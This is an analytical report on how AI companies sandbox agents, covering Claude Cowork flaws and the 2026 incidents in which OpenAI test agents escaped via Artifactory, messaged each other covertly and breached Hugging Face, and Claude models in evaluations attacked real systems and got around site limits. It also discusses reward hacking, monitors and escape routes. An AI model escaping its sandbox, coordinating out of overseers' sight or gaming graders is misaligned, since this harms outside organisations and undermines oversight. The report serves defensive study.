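Anthropic has since changed the design again. In July 2026, it announced in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* that Cowork could run on Anthropic's servers, so work continues after the user closes the laptop. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, and local sessions remain only for existing desktop installations.

Each Cowork session in the cloud has its own temporary sandbox, which holds both the agent loop and the code. All the sandbox's traffic passes through a proxy outside it, so the code can't change the proxy's rules. Cowork in the cloud is therefore closer to claude.ai than to the original desktop product.

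This keeps generated code off the user's computer, but any local file that Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that a cloud session can reach local folders, MCP servers and the browser through the desktop app while the app is open. Users still have to decide which of these to connect.

### Project settings that took effect too early

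Before Claude Code works in a new folder, it asks the user whether they trust the folder. A software project can include its own Claude Code settings, so a team doesn't have to configure every computer separately. But a stranger may have written those settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

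The sandbox for shell commands offered little protection because Claude Code reads settings and runs hooks outside it. According to Anthropic's article, the fix in each case was to wait for the user's consent before reading or running the project's configuration.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes the repairs differently. Donenfeld and Vanunu work for Check Point, the security company that reported three flaws in how Claude Code handled project settings. They say Anthropic answered the first report with a clearer warning, and fixed the other two flaws by preventing MCP servers from starting, and Claude Code from contacting any server, until the user had agreed. The three repairs took 36, 19 and 61 days.

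A similar mistake appeared soon afterwards. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes versions of Claude Code that read a project's permission settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53, but the recurrence suggests that it hadn't yet checked everything that happens when Claude Code starts.

Claude Code now also ignores project settings that would turn on auto mode or skip permission checks, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Delaying the settings until the user accepts the trust prompt doesn't protect people who accept it without reading it, but ignoring the settings protects them too. The approval figures suggest there may be many such people.

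### Activity that security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. When Cowork runs locally, EDR software treats the virtual machine as a single program and can't inspect what happens inside. If a script in the virtual machine searches the shared folder for passwords, the company's security team may miss behaviour that would have raised an alarm if the script had run directly on the computer. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports the same concern from Armadin, a security company. Virtual machines used to be mainly a developer's tool, but Cowork puts them on the computers of people who may not know they have one.

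Anthropic lets administrators export records of Cowork's activity, but acknowledges that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. The records can include prompts, responses, tool use and errors, and Anthropic sends them only after an administrator sets up a destination. In June 2026, Cowork was missing from Anthropic's audit logs and its Compliance API, a service for retrieving records. The Compliance API now covers it.

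These records help an investigator, but the company has to rely on Anthropic's software to report on Anthropic's agent. Anthropic also notes that if hidden instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before Claude reads it, even though this adds delay.

Moving the loop and the MCP servers to the host should make local sessions somewhat easier to monitor, since EDR software can observe ordinary programs there. Cloud sessions are harder to monitor because the work happens entirely outside the customer's computers. A company that requires live monitoring of every command may find Claude Code easier to approve than Cowork, even though Claude Code has a weaker boundary.

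### Did the standard parts hold?

Anthropic concludes that standard components such as hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp worked, while the parts it added itself failed. Its main example is the proxy that let Cowork users' files leave through an approved address. The trust-prompt flaws are also examples, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) describes another, a version of Claude Desktop that didn't check the contents of the virtual machine's disk image before starting the machine. An update fixed that flaw.

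Armadin found another weakness in Anthropic's own software, this time in the Windows service that controls Cowork's virtual machine. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic rejected the finding in March 2026 because an attacker would already need to be running code on the computer. The objection is reasonable, since such an attacker could probably read the user's files anyway, but controlling the virtual machine would also let the attacker work where EDR software can't monitor them. Anthropic's May article doesn't include the finding among the risks the company missed.

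A later case complicates the conclusion, because a standard component, the Linux kernel, failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI combined a kernel flaw with an overly broad shared folder to reach files across a Mac, and that Anthropic closed their report without a direct fix. The hypervisor apparently wasn't breached, but Anthropic had shared so much of the Mac with the virtual machine that a flaw inside it endangered the host. The finding also contradicts the May article's description of what the virtual machine could access.

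Anthropic is reporting on itself, and it decides which incidents to describe and which reports count as security flaws. Its account is still more credible than a list of features, because it includes several embarrassing failures. But "held" can only mean that Anthropic knew of no break. The general conclusion is probably right, because new code usually has more undiscovered flaws than code that many companies have tested for years, but Anthropic's few cases can't establish it.

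It is harder to act on, because a hypervisor can't determine which folder an accountant wants to share or whose account may receive a file. Every company that sells an agent has to write or configure something that makes those decisions. The company can keep that part small and pay outsiders to attack it. Anthropic made that part larger when it moved Cowork's file tools to the host, because its own permission checks took over work that the hypervisor had been doing.

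## How do AI labs isolate their own training and testing?

AI companies also run agents long before they have a product to sell. They train and test their models on internal systems, called a research environment, where agents write and run code much as customers' agents do but are harder to contain.

### How research differs from a product

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have completed its safety training. Companies train many agents through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a large number of tasks and a grader rewards the results it accepts. A model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking.

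Testers also switch safeguards off. OpenAI releases its models with classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, but it runs hacking tests without them so that it measures only the model. The model is therefore at its most capable and least restrained during these tests.

Research also involves far more runs than anyone can watch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for security incidents and found four serious ones. Many of those runs may have had no internet connection, so the figures don't give a useful failure rate for the models, but at this scale a lab has to plan for rare events.

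The other difference is what lies next to the sandbox. Before July 2026, OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python and a browser. Runs had limited internet access or none. The containers got software packages from an internal copy that OpenAI kept in Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. Many runs used the same Artifactory login.

Like the egress proxies described earlier, Artifactory was one of the few things a sandboxed agent could contact. It was also on OpenAI's own network and could fetch material from the internet. The isolation of thousands of sandboxes therefore depended partly on a package store that JFrog hadn't designed to contain a hostile AI model.

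### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it didn't intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to solve exercises inside their sandboxes. Many looked for the solutions online instead, and guessed that Hugging Face might host them.

They got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Problems with this service began two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

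| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for each other in Artifactory. By 26 May some have reached the internet through it, and an internal team notices. |
| 26 June – 5 July | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator access to Artifactory. An alert on 27 June leads staff to the test, but they let it continue. After the service crashes, OpenAI takes it offline. |
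| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests after making repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory again, using a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face incident, informs the company and stops the tests. |
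| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face 12 days after they first got out and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that OpenAI's employees didn't know about the intrusion for several days.

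The alert that finally started the investigation was about other agents attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure, not about Hugging Face. Those agents had gained administrator control of a cluster of servers. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. If the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's systems, investigators could have taken much longer to find the link.

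Hugging Face suffered the most. Agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. They stored files in one outside user's account and ran part of the attack from a Modal customer's exposed sandbox. OpenAI has since been reviewing its models' activity more widely, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

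OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The clearest was the alert on 27 June, which staff traced to ExploitGym. They knew that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. When OpenAI repaired Artifactory about a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered.

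OpenAI's repairs were sensible but narrow. It removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the known vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted what agents could request from it. Agents still found another way through Artifactory one day after testing resumed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. When agents make thousands of attempts, removing a nonessential service is safer than repairing its flaws one by one.

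### Would OpenAI's product safeguards have stopped it?

The OpenAI agents that customers use run inside a production harness, with a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and an automatic reviewer that checks their actions. The agents in the July tests had none of these.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt can make these attempts more than 100 times rarer. It also ran the automatic reviewer on a set of runs from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

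These results are good news for customers, but customers still need a sandbox. If a model would otherwise attack the infrastructure in 100 runs out of 10,000, a hundredfold reduction still leaves one attack. OpenAI also already knew what had happened when it tested the reviewer. A flag would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had already let a test continue after an alert in June.

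Some of these safeguards could have stayed on. A classifier that refuses to help with hacking would spoil a hacking test, but a reviewer that steps in only when an agent leaves the exercise wouldn't, because finding the answers on someone else's server isn't the skill the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before the incident, the company mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It didn't monitor every run that used tools. Since August it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol.

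### An offline copy of the web

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before allowing it to restart. The new rules required stronger sandboxes for any code a model had written, and network controls designed to prevent a single compromised run or service from opening a route to the internet.

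On 20 September those controls failed when a research model used a misconfigured DNS server to contact an outside chatbot during a search task that should have been isolated. DNS is easy to overlook, and the firewalls of hosted sandboxes are another example of this.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's rules, published in August, required staff to pause a run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Detection had improved greatly since July. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. KSL dates the failure to 2 September, which fits an 11-day suspension less well.

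OpenAI now runs all reinforcement learning on its most advanced models offline. An agent can still practise web research, but it searches and opens pages that OpenAI saved earlier. If it looks up the instructions for a Python package, for example, it gets a saved copy and the package's website receives no request. An agent that tried to fill in a form on a saved page couldn't affect the site's owner. Codex's default web search works in a similar way.

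The computers are not completely cut off. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation impractical because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. The other layers have to keep agents away from those connections.

#### Why the layers must be independent

OpenAI combines restricted containers, virtual machines, network controls and systems that detect unauthorised activity. Combining them helps less if one flaw can defeat several at once.

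Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and an agent has a 10% chance of getting through each. If the chances are independent, the agent's chance of getting out is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now add one shared service that gives the agent a 1% chance of bypassing all three layers:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011, or about 1.1%

With these invented numbers, the shared service makes an escape 11 times as likely, even though it is far harder to exploit than any single layer. A fourth layer would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the service. Artifactory was this kind of service, and OpenAI says it has since reconfigured its environment to remove shared services that might be vulnerable.

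#### Attacks by OpenAI's own models

OpenAI then told its strongest models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, to break the new environment. Their tasks included escaping from a sandbox, reaching services they had no permission to use and communicating with agents that should have been separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The agents found previously unknown flaws and wrong settings, including some that let them escape virtual machines, reach outside resources or communicate across sandboxes.

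OpenAI says it fixed the flaws it found. It also contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. Many of the products described earlier rely on these components, so OpenAI's campaign may have made other companies' sandboxes safer too. The campaign is also a warning that mature components can still have serious flaws, and that a strong model with enough attempts can find weaknesses even in a microVM.

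According to Radar Digital, OpenAI's tests found no simple route to the internet that its monitoring would miss. Kitson reports the stronger claim that monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around the controls. OpenAI can support this claim better in a planned test than in ordinary work, because in a test it knows what its agents are trying to do and can check whether they succeeded. But a test doesn't cover methods that none of the agents tried. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

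OpenAI accepts that future models may discover more weaknesses, so it has made continuous security testing a condition for approving new training. Passing the tests in September doesn't give later models approval. This is probably the most useful part of the redesign, because research systems change constantly and a server configured correctly in October may be misconfigured by December.

### The cost to research

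OpenAI says the August changes alone brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. That pause and the suspension in September add up to 25 days of stopped training in less than three months, though they didn't cover exactly the same work.

In August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller ones continued. Many runs involving Astra, its next model, also had to wait until engineers moved them to the new environment. OpenAI moved safety research first.

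OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. A team with a fixed amount of computing power for both can therefore do only about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of the work it could do without monitoring. The actual loss varies between types of work, and this figure excludes engineers' time.

Training an agent offline, using only saved pages, may also leave it less prepared for real websites, which change, crash and ask people to log in. But saved pages let researchers compare results more fairly, because every run can use the same material.

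The full effect isn't known, but losing 25 days is a serious setback for a company that releases new models every few months. Rivals that accept weaker isolation could gain time, at least until they too have an incident.

### Anthropic's open connections

In Anthropic's most serious cases, Claude could reach real systems without escaping from anything, because the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its records and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner.

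The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5, but it had enabled internet access deliberately, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

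Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic paused the tests and added a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation.

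A review of recent internal evaluations found no case in which Claude had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had exploited, but without compromising any system outside the sandbox.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to have the model look for weaknesses under close supervision. They must also make sure the task is possible, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. OpenAI lists impossible tasks among the causes of its own incident. In May one of its agents had started probing Artifactory because a spreadsheet task depended on files it couldn't reach.

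Another of Anthropic's rules is that the prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than state that it has no internet access. If that statement is false, the model may conclude that the real systems it encounters are part of the simulation. The instruction not to use the internet still applies if the sandbox fails to block access.

#### The October disclosure

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, and avoided the limits of its own tool for reading web pages.

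Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The company considers these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents and says those it has found so far had minimal effects. The affected organisations asked not to be named, so outsiders have little information to check that judgement.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Its August rule had applied to cybersecurity tests, where models are expected to attack something. The October cases were closer to ordinary work, where an agent can do harm without hacking skills, for example by sending a form to the wrong people. The suspension covers only evaluations, but some of the disclosed behaviour occurred while Anthropic's employees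 were using Claude, so that use still needs other controls.

### How the two responses compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main failure | A shared internal service gave agents a way out | A partner had left a test environment connected to the internet |
| Where live internet access has stopped | Reinforcement learning on its most advanced models | Internal evaluations |
| Response to a suspicious action | In August: alert staff, who pause the run unless they can rule out a violation within 30 minutes | Block the action, end the task and alert a person |
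| Use of its own models to attack the sandbox | Yes, and it is now a condition for new training | Yes, and it asks outside testers to do the same |
| Reported cost | Two training pauses, about 20% extra computing power for monitored runs | Pauses of several weeks for higher-risk training, and about 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security and related work |

Anthropic had moved most of those engineers before the July incidents, as part of a security campaign that began in April. During that campaign it also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The campaign largely overlooked evaluations, especially those that partners ran.

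Anthropic's approach to stopping a run is better in theory. An agent can do a lot of damage in the half hour that OpenAI allowed its staff, and September's run lasted much longer than that. A classifier that blocks actions immediately will also interrupt some harmless work, but in a test this usually just means repeating the run. Using a classifier in training is riskier because the model might learn to avoid it. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in training to avoid rewarding this.

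OpenAI has the better replacement for live web access because its agents can still practise research on stored pages, whereas an evaluation that loses web access can no longer cover tasks that depend on it. Neither company can fully test offline how a model will treat real websites, where the behaviour Anthropic disclosed in October appeared. Customers will give the released models live access, so both companies will eventually need a small number of closely supervised tests with real connections, or imitation websites realistic enough to produce the same mistakes.

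### Did the sandboxes fail, or the models?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI later concluded that the cause was misaligned behaviour, in which models tried to solve hard tasks using strategies their developers didn't want.

Some outsiders focus on the infrastructure. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a specialist in Linux containers, argues that agents will exploit whatever they can and are already good at combining several flaws. It concludes that kernel flaws prevent containers from isolating the code inside them, and it also doubts that limiting network access is a reliable safeguard. On this view, the agents behaved like any capable attacker, and OpenAI should have designed its infrastructure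 to withstand one.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI still hasn't understood the problem and treats it as mostly "prosaic". In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, he approves of some of the security plan but objects that OpenAI's report, unlike the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, includes almost none of the models' own reasoning. Without that reasoning, readers can't check OpenAI's explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

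In an experiment, Anthropic's researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 wasn't in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the misleading instructions can't fully explain what it did. Anthropic adds that its models never tried to hide evidence and sometimes tried to stop the task. It considers such offensive actions unlikely in ordinary use.

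In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Another AI model simulated all the systems under attack, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen on real ones. It does suggest that cheating during training is a plausible cause of such attacks, and companies can reduce that cheating. When Anthropic checked its training environments in the spring, it found problems in more than 10% of them.

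Mowshowitz is right that better sandboxes alone won't solve this. Agents kept returning to Artifactory from May to July, and a model that keeps looking for gaps can exploit any future mistake. But the infrastructure argument is a better guide to what a lab should do first. Engineers can already check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, but nobody can yet reliably check whether an unfinished model will stay within its limits. A lab also has to run the model to find out, so it needs the sandbox beforehand.

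### Does EU law cover internal tests?

Regulators may intervene in how AI labs contain and test their models. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they do this, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

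Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests. The argument looks strongest for the model behind most of the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI never intended to release it. But the reason for exempting research is hard to apply to a test that breaks into another company's production systems. If the lawyers are right, the AI Act would protect the customers of a released model but not an outside company that the same model attacks during testing.

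## Should a company run its own agents in the sandbox it sells?

A company that sells a sandbox could also run its own agents in it. Its employees would notice faults before customers did, and its engineers would have only one system to repair. But a serious flaw would expose the company and its customers at the same time.

### One system or two?

Google and AWS both built isolation tools for their own services and later published the code. Google was an early user of containers on its internal systems and developed gVisor because it needed to make them more secure (Brewer, 2020, *gVisor*). It open-sourced gVisor in May 2018. At the time, Lacasse wrote that many security experts advised against running untrusted programs in ordinary containers (2018, *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime*).

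AWS built Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, two services that run customers' programs. Lambda had relied on traditional virtual machines. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), Lambda's customers wanted faster scaling and shorter delays than AWS could achieve with those machines. AWS published Firecracker's code at the end of 2018 but kept its management software private.

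AWS moved Lambda's internal users to Firecracker before any outside customers. Agache and colleagues say this lowered the risk because engineers could look at those users' code and measurements instead of waiting for outsiders to report subtle faults. For security, AWS turned off hyperthreading on the new servers, a feature that lets one processor core run two threads at once. Turning it off changed the timing of some programs and exposed minor bugs in AWS's developer kit and in a library from the Apache project.

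Internal use didn't remove the need for a second system, though. When some customers reported slow DNS lookups, AWS could move them back to the old system only because it was still running. AWS then traced the slow lookups to a wrong setting.

AWS's employees weren't trying to break out of Firecracker either, so their programs tested its reliability much more than its security. An AI lab's research agents can test a sandbox's security. OpenAI's attacks on its own research sandboxes, for example, led to repairs in open components that many products use. A lab therefore gets much of the benefit of shared testing when its research agents and customers use the same components, even if they run on separate servers.

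gVisor's history also shows how far shared testing can reach. Google's *gVisor one year later* (2019) describes moving the project's bug list to a public tracker and receiving contributions from dozens of outside users. Tencent's engineers later repaired the compatibility faults that their own tests had found. In October 2026 gVisor's developers announced that Google's project is moving to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

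According to Brewer, gVisor protected users of four Google Cloud products from a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in 2020. But because all four relied on gVisor, a serious flaw in gVisor itself could have exposed them all. Today, such a flaw could also affect claude.ai and some of Modal's sandboxes.

#### When two systems are worth the cost

Suppose, for illustration, that one shared system has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the company splits the same engineers between two systems, each gets less attention, so suppose the chance rises to 3% for each.

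| | One shared system | Two separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach somewhere | 2% | 1 − 0.97² = 5.9% |
| Chance that company and customers are both exposed | 2% | 0.03² = 0.09% |

The company with two systems has more breaches but almost never a double one. Let *L* be the damage from exposing either group alone, and *J* the extra damage from exposing both at once:

expected damage, shared = 0.02 × (2*L* + *J*)

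expected damage, separate = 0.06 × *L* + 0.0009 × *J*

The two are equal when *J* is about 1.05 × *L*. With these numbers, separate systems are worth having if a double breach would do more than about three times the damage of a single one. The calculation also assumes that the two systems have unrelated flaws, which isn't the case if they depend on the same kernel or share a package store.

A double breach could easily be that bad for an AI lab. When OpenAI's network controls failed in September, it suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. If customers' agents had been running on the same system, OpenAI would also have had to shut down a product or keep it running with a known vulnerability.

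OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, employees' use and customers' use as separate settings. OpenAI emphasises sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for employees' use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale for customers' use.

Whether an agent should run in the sandbox a company sells depends more on how dangerous the work is than on who is doing it. Since August, OpenAI has required its strictest security for work with Astra or models specialised in hacking, and for all other cybersecurity work. An employee who uses a released model to repair a web page is doing much the same thing as a customer. That agent can run in the product, and probably should, because a company whose staff use a better sandbox has less reason to improve the one it sells. A research agent with its safeguards switched off should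 run outside the product.

Employees' agents may still need tighter access rules than customers' agents, because the same sandbox with the same settings is riskier when the agent inside can stop a service that thousands of customers use. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service had become routine, though it would have refused to do so a year earlier.

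A start-up as small as Daytona has less choice, because it can hardly maintain two good sandboxes. It can run its own coding agents under an ordinary customer account, with no special access to the software that controls everyone's machines. It also needs a way to repair the service that doesn't depend on the service itself, or one failure could lock out the engineers who have to fix it.

### Build or buy?

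Daytona names Anthropic and OpenAI among its customers, although both labs also build sandboxes. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* describes a talk on 1 July 2026 by Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, about designing a "sandbox cloud" for agents. He preferred microVMs to containers and gVisor, and put security ahead of speed. OpenAI therefore appears to build some sandboxes and rent others.

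Renting can save a lab the work of making thousands of machines start quickly. Quick starts also keep GPUs busy, according to Burazin, Daytona's chief executive. Renting can also give the lab access to more machines than it would want to own. Agache and colleagues explain in their account of Lambda that a provider's costs depend on how many machines it needs at peak times, while its revenue depends on average use. Unrelated customers rarely all peak together, so a provider that serves many of them needs fewer spare machines for each.

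For *N* unrelated workloads of the same size, a simple version is:

machines needed = *N* × average + 3 × spread × √*N*

"Spread" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much one workload's demand varies, and the factor of 3 covers nearly all peaks. Suppose each workload uses 10 machines on average, with a spread of 10. An owner running one workload needs 40 machines, so 100 separate owners need 4,000 in total, while a provider that serves all 100 needs 1,300.

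The saving disappears if the workloads peak together, because the provider then needs 4,000 machines again. Agache and colleagues note that programs from one customer, and to some extent from one industry, behave like a single workload. A lab that starts thousands of training sandboxes at once therefore saves little by pooling them with each other, and would save more by sharing machines with unrelated companies. Most of Daytona's revenue comes from post-training, so its customers may be too similar for it to save as much as a general cloud provider.

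Burazin also told Dina that he expects a shortage of ordinary processors that will be worse than the shortage of GPUs. He sells access to processors, so he has an interest in the forecast. If he is right, a lab that hasn't reserved a share of a supplier's machines could find the supplier sold out just when its own machines are full.

#### What the supplier gets to see

The model doesn't have to run on the supplier's machines, because the sandbox needs only the model's commands. But the supplier still handles the code the model writes and the tasks it is practising, and a rival could learn a lot about the lab's plans from those. If the tests that grade the work also run on the supplier's machines, an intruder who altered the results could change what the model learns.

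The lab also shares the supplier with its competitors, so another flaw in Daytona's access controls like the one Vidoc Security found could affect several labs at once.

A supplier can also change its software after the lab has approved it. Anthropic warns of this with tools that run on someone else's servers, and the warning applies equally to a rented sandbox. IsDown's *Some sandbox functionality is degraded when using CIDR allowlists* describes a small example at Modal. After a code change, Modal applied some customers' network allowlists too strictly, which blocked functions for running commands and handling files. Modal fixed the fault, but a lab with thousands of runs in progress would have had to wait for the fix, whereas it could have started repairing its own system immediately.

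Building in-house isn't automatically safer, as OpenAI's Artifactory service showed. Renting has one security advantage. An agent that escapes from a supplier's machine ends up on the supplier's network, not on the lab's internal network with its research servers. But the supplier's network also serves other customers, who never agreed to share machines with an unfinished model, so the lab should at least tell the supplier what kind of agent it plans to run.

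How the two labs handle this isn't public. Kahn lists both as Daytona customers but doesn't say what they use it for. Dina names Meta, Cohere and Handshake as users and mentions neither lab. Neither article reports how many sandboxes the labs rent or whether unreleased models run in them. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether its August rules for research apply to rented machines. The work could be anything from one team's experiment to a large part of a training run, so Daytona's customer list is weak evidence that a lab would trust Daytona with sensitive research.

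A lab could sensibly rent machines for ordinary programming exercises, especially those based on public code, and keep hacking tests and its strongest unreleased models in-house. It would then pay for its own isolation only where a leak or an escape would be most serious.

#### Using someone else's open component

Many sandbox companies adopt Firecracker or gVisor and build the rest themselves. This saves them years of work, but it doesn't automatically give them the security that AWS or Google has.

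Among other measures, AWS turns off hyperthreading and the sharing of identical memory pages on its Firecracker servers to make it harder for one customer's code to infer another's data. Agache and colleagues consider all these measures necessary in a public cloud, but they recognise that users in less demanding settings may skip some of them for speed. Firecracker does not address attacks that exploit a processor's power use or temperature, so anyone who adopts it has to deal with those elsewhere.

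Even routine patching needs its own system. AWS patches Lambda by replacing the entire software image on each server, then checks that every server has the new version. A buyer who sees "built on Firecracker" on a start-up's website should therefore ask which of AWS's protective settings the start-up uses and how quickly it installs patches.

The start-up also has to write the software that assigns machines and checks customers' keys. Anthropic found that the parts it added itself were weaker than the standard components, and a start-up should expect the same. It would do better to spend its testing budget on its own software than on another review of Firecracker.

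### Who is responsible for a sandbox left open?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also used a Modal customer's sandbox. *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the customer was running ExploitGym, the same hacking test that OpenAI's agents were trying to solve. Neither Modal nor OpenAI named the customer or said whether the agents took any data.

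Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the customer had built an application that compiled and ran code in a Modal sandbox, and had put it at a public address without a login. Anyone on the internet could submit code, and the agent did. Modal says the code stayed inside that customer's container and affected no other customer's work.

Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Axios that the vulnerability was in the customer's code and that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way" (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). A note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, makes the same distinction between the platform and the customer's configuration.

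If Modal's account is correct, its isolation worked, because nothing crossed from one customer to another or to the host. But this didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agent used the sandbox as a base for attacks over the internet, and container isolation doesn't stop outgoing traffic that the network rules allow.

Two settings made this possible. The first let strangers submit code. Modal says this is never the default, and it is right that the customer allowed it. The second let the sandbox contact outside systems. Modal advises customers to restrict outgoing traffic to what an application needs, but its sandboxes can reach any public address by default, and the customer may simply not have changed that.

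| Task | Provider's duty | Customer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping tenants apart | Run and patch the isolation layer | Avoid putting people who don't trust each other in one sandbox |
| Deciding who may run code | Offer logins and require them by default | Keep the login on, or limit what strangers can do |
| Limiting outgoing traffic | Enforce the rules outside the sandbox and choose a safe default | List the destinations the task needs |
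| Protecting keys | Keep stored keys away from the code | Use keys with few permissions and cancel exposed ones |
| Noticing abuse | Watch for attacks that leave its network | Watch for activity that the application shouldn't produce |
| Responding | Stop the sandbox and warn the people affected | Repair the application and help to trace what happened |

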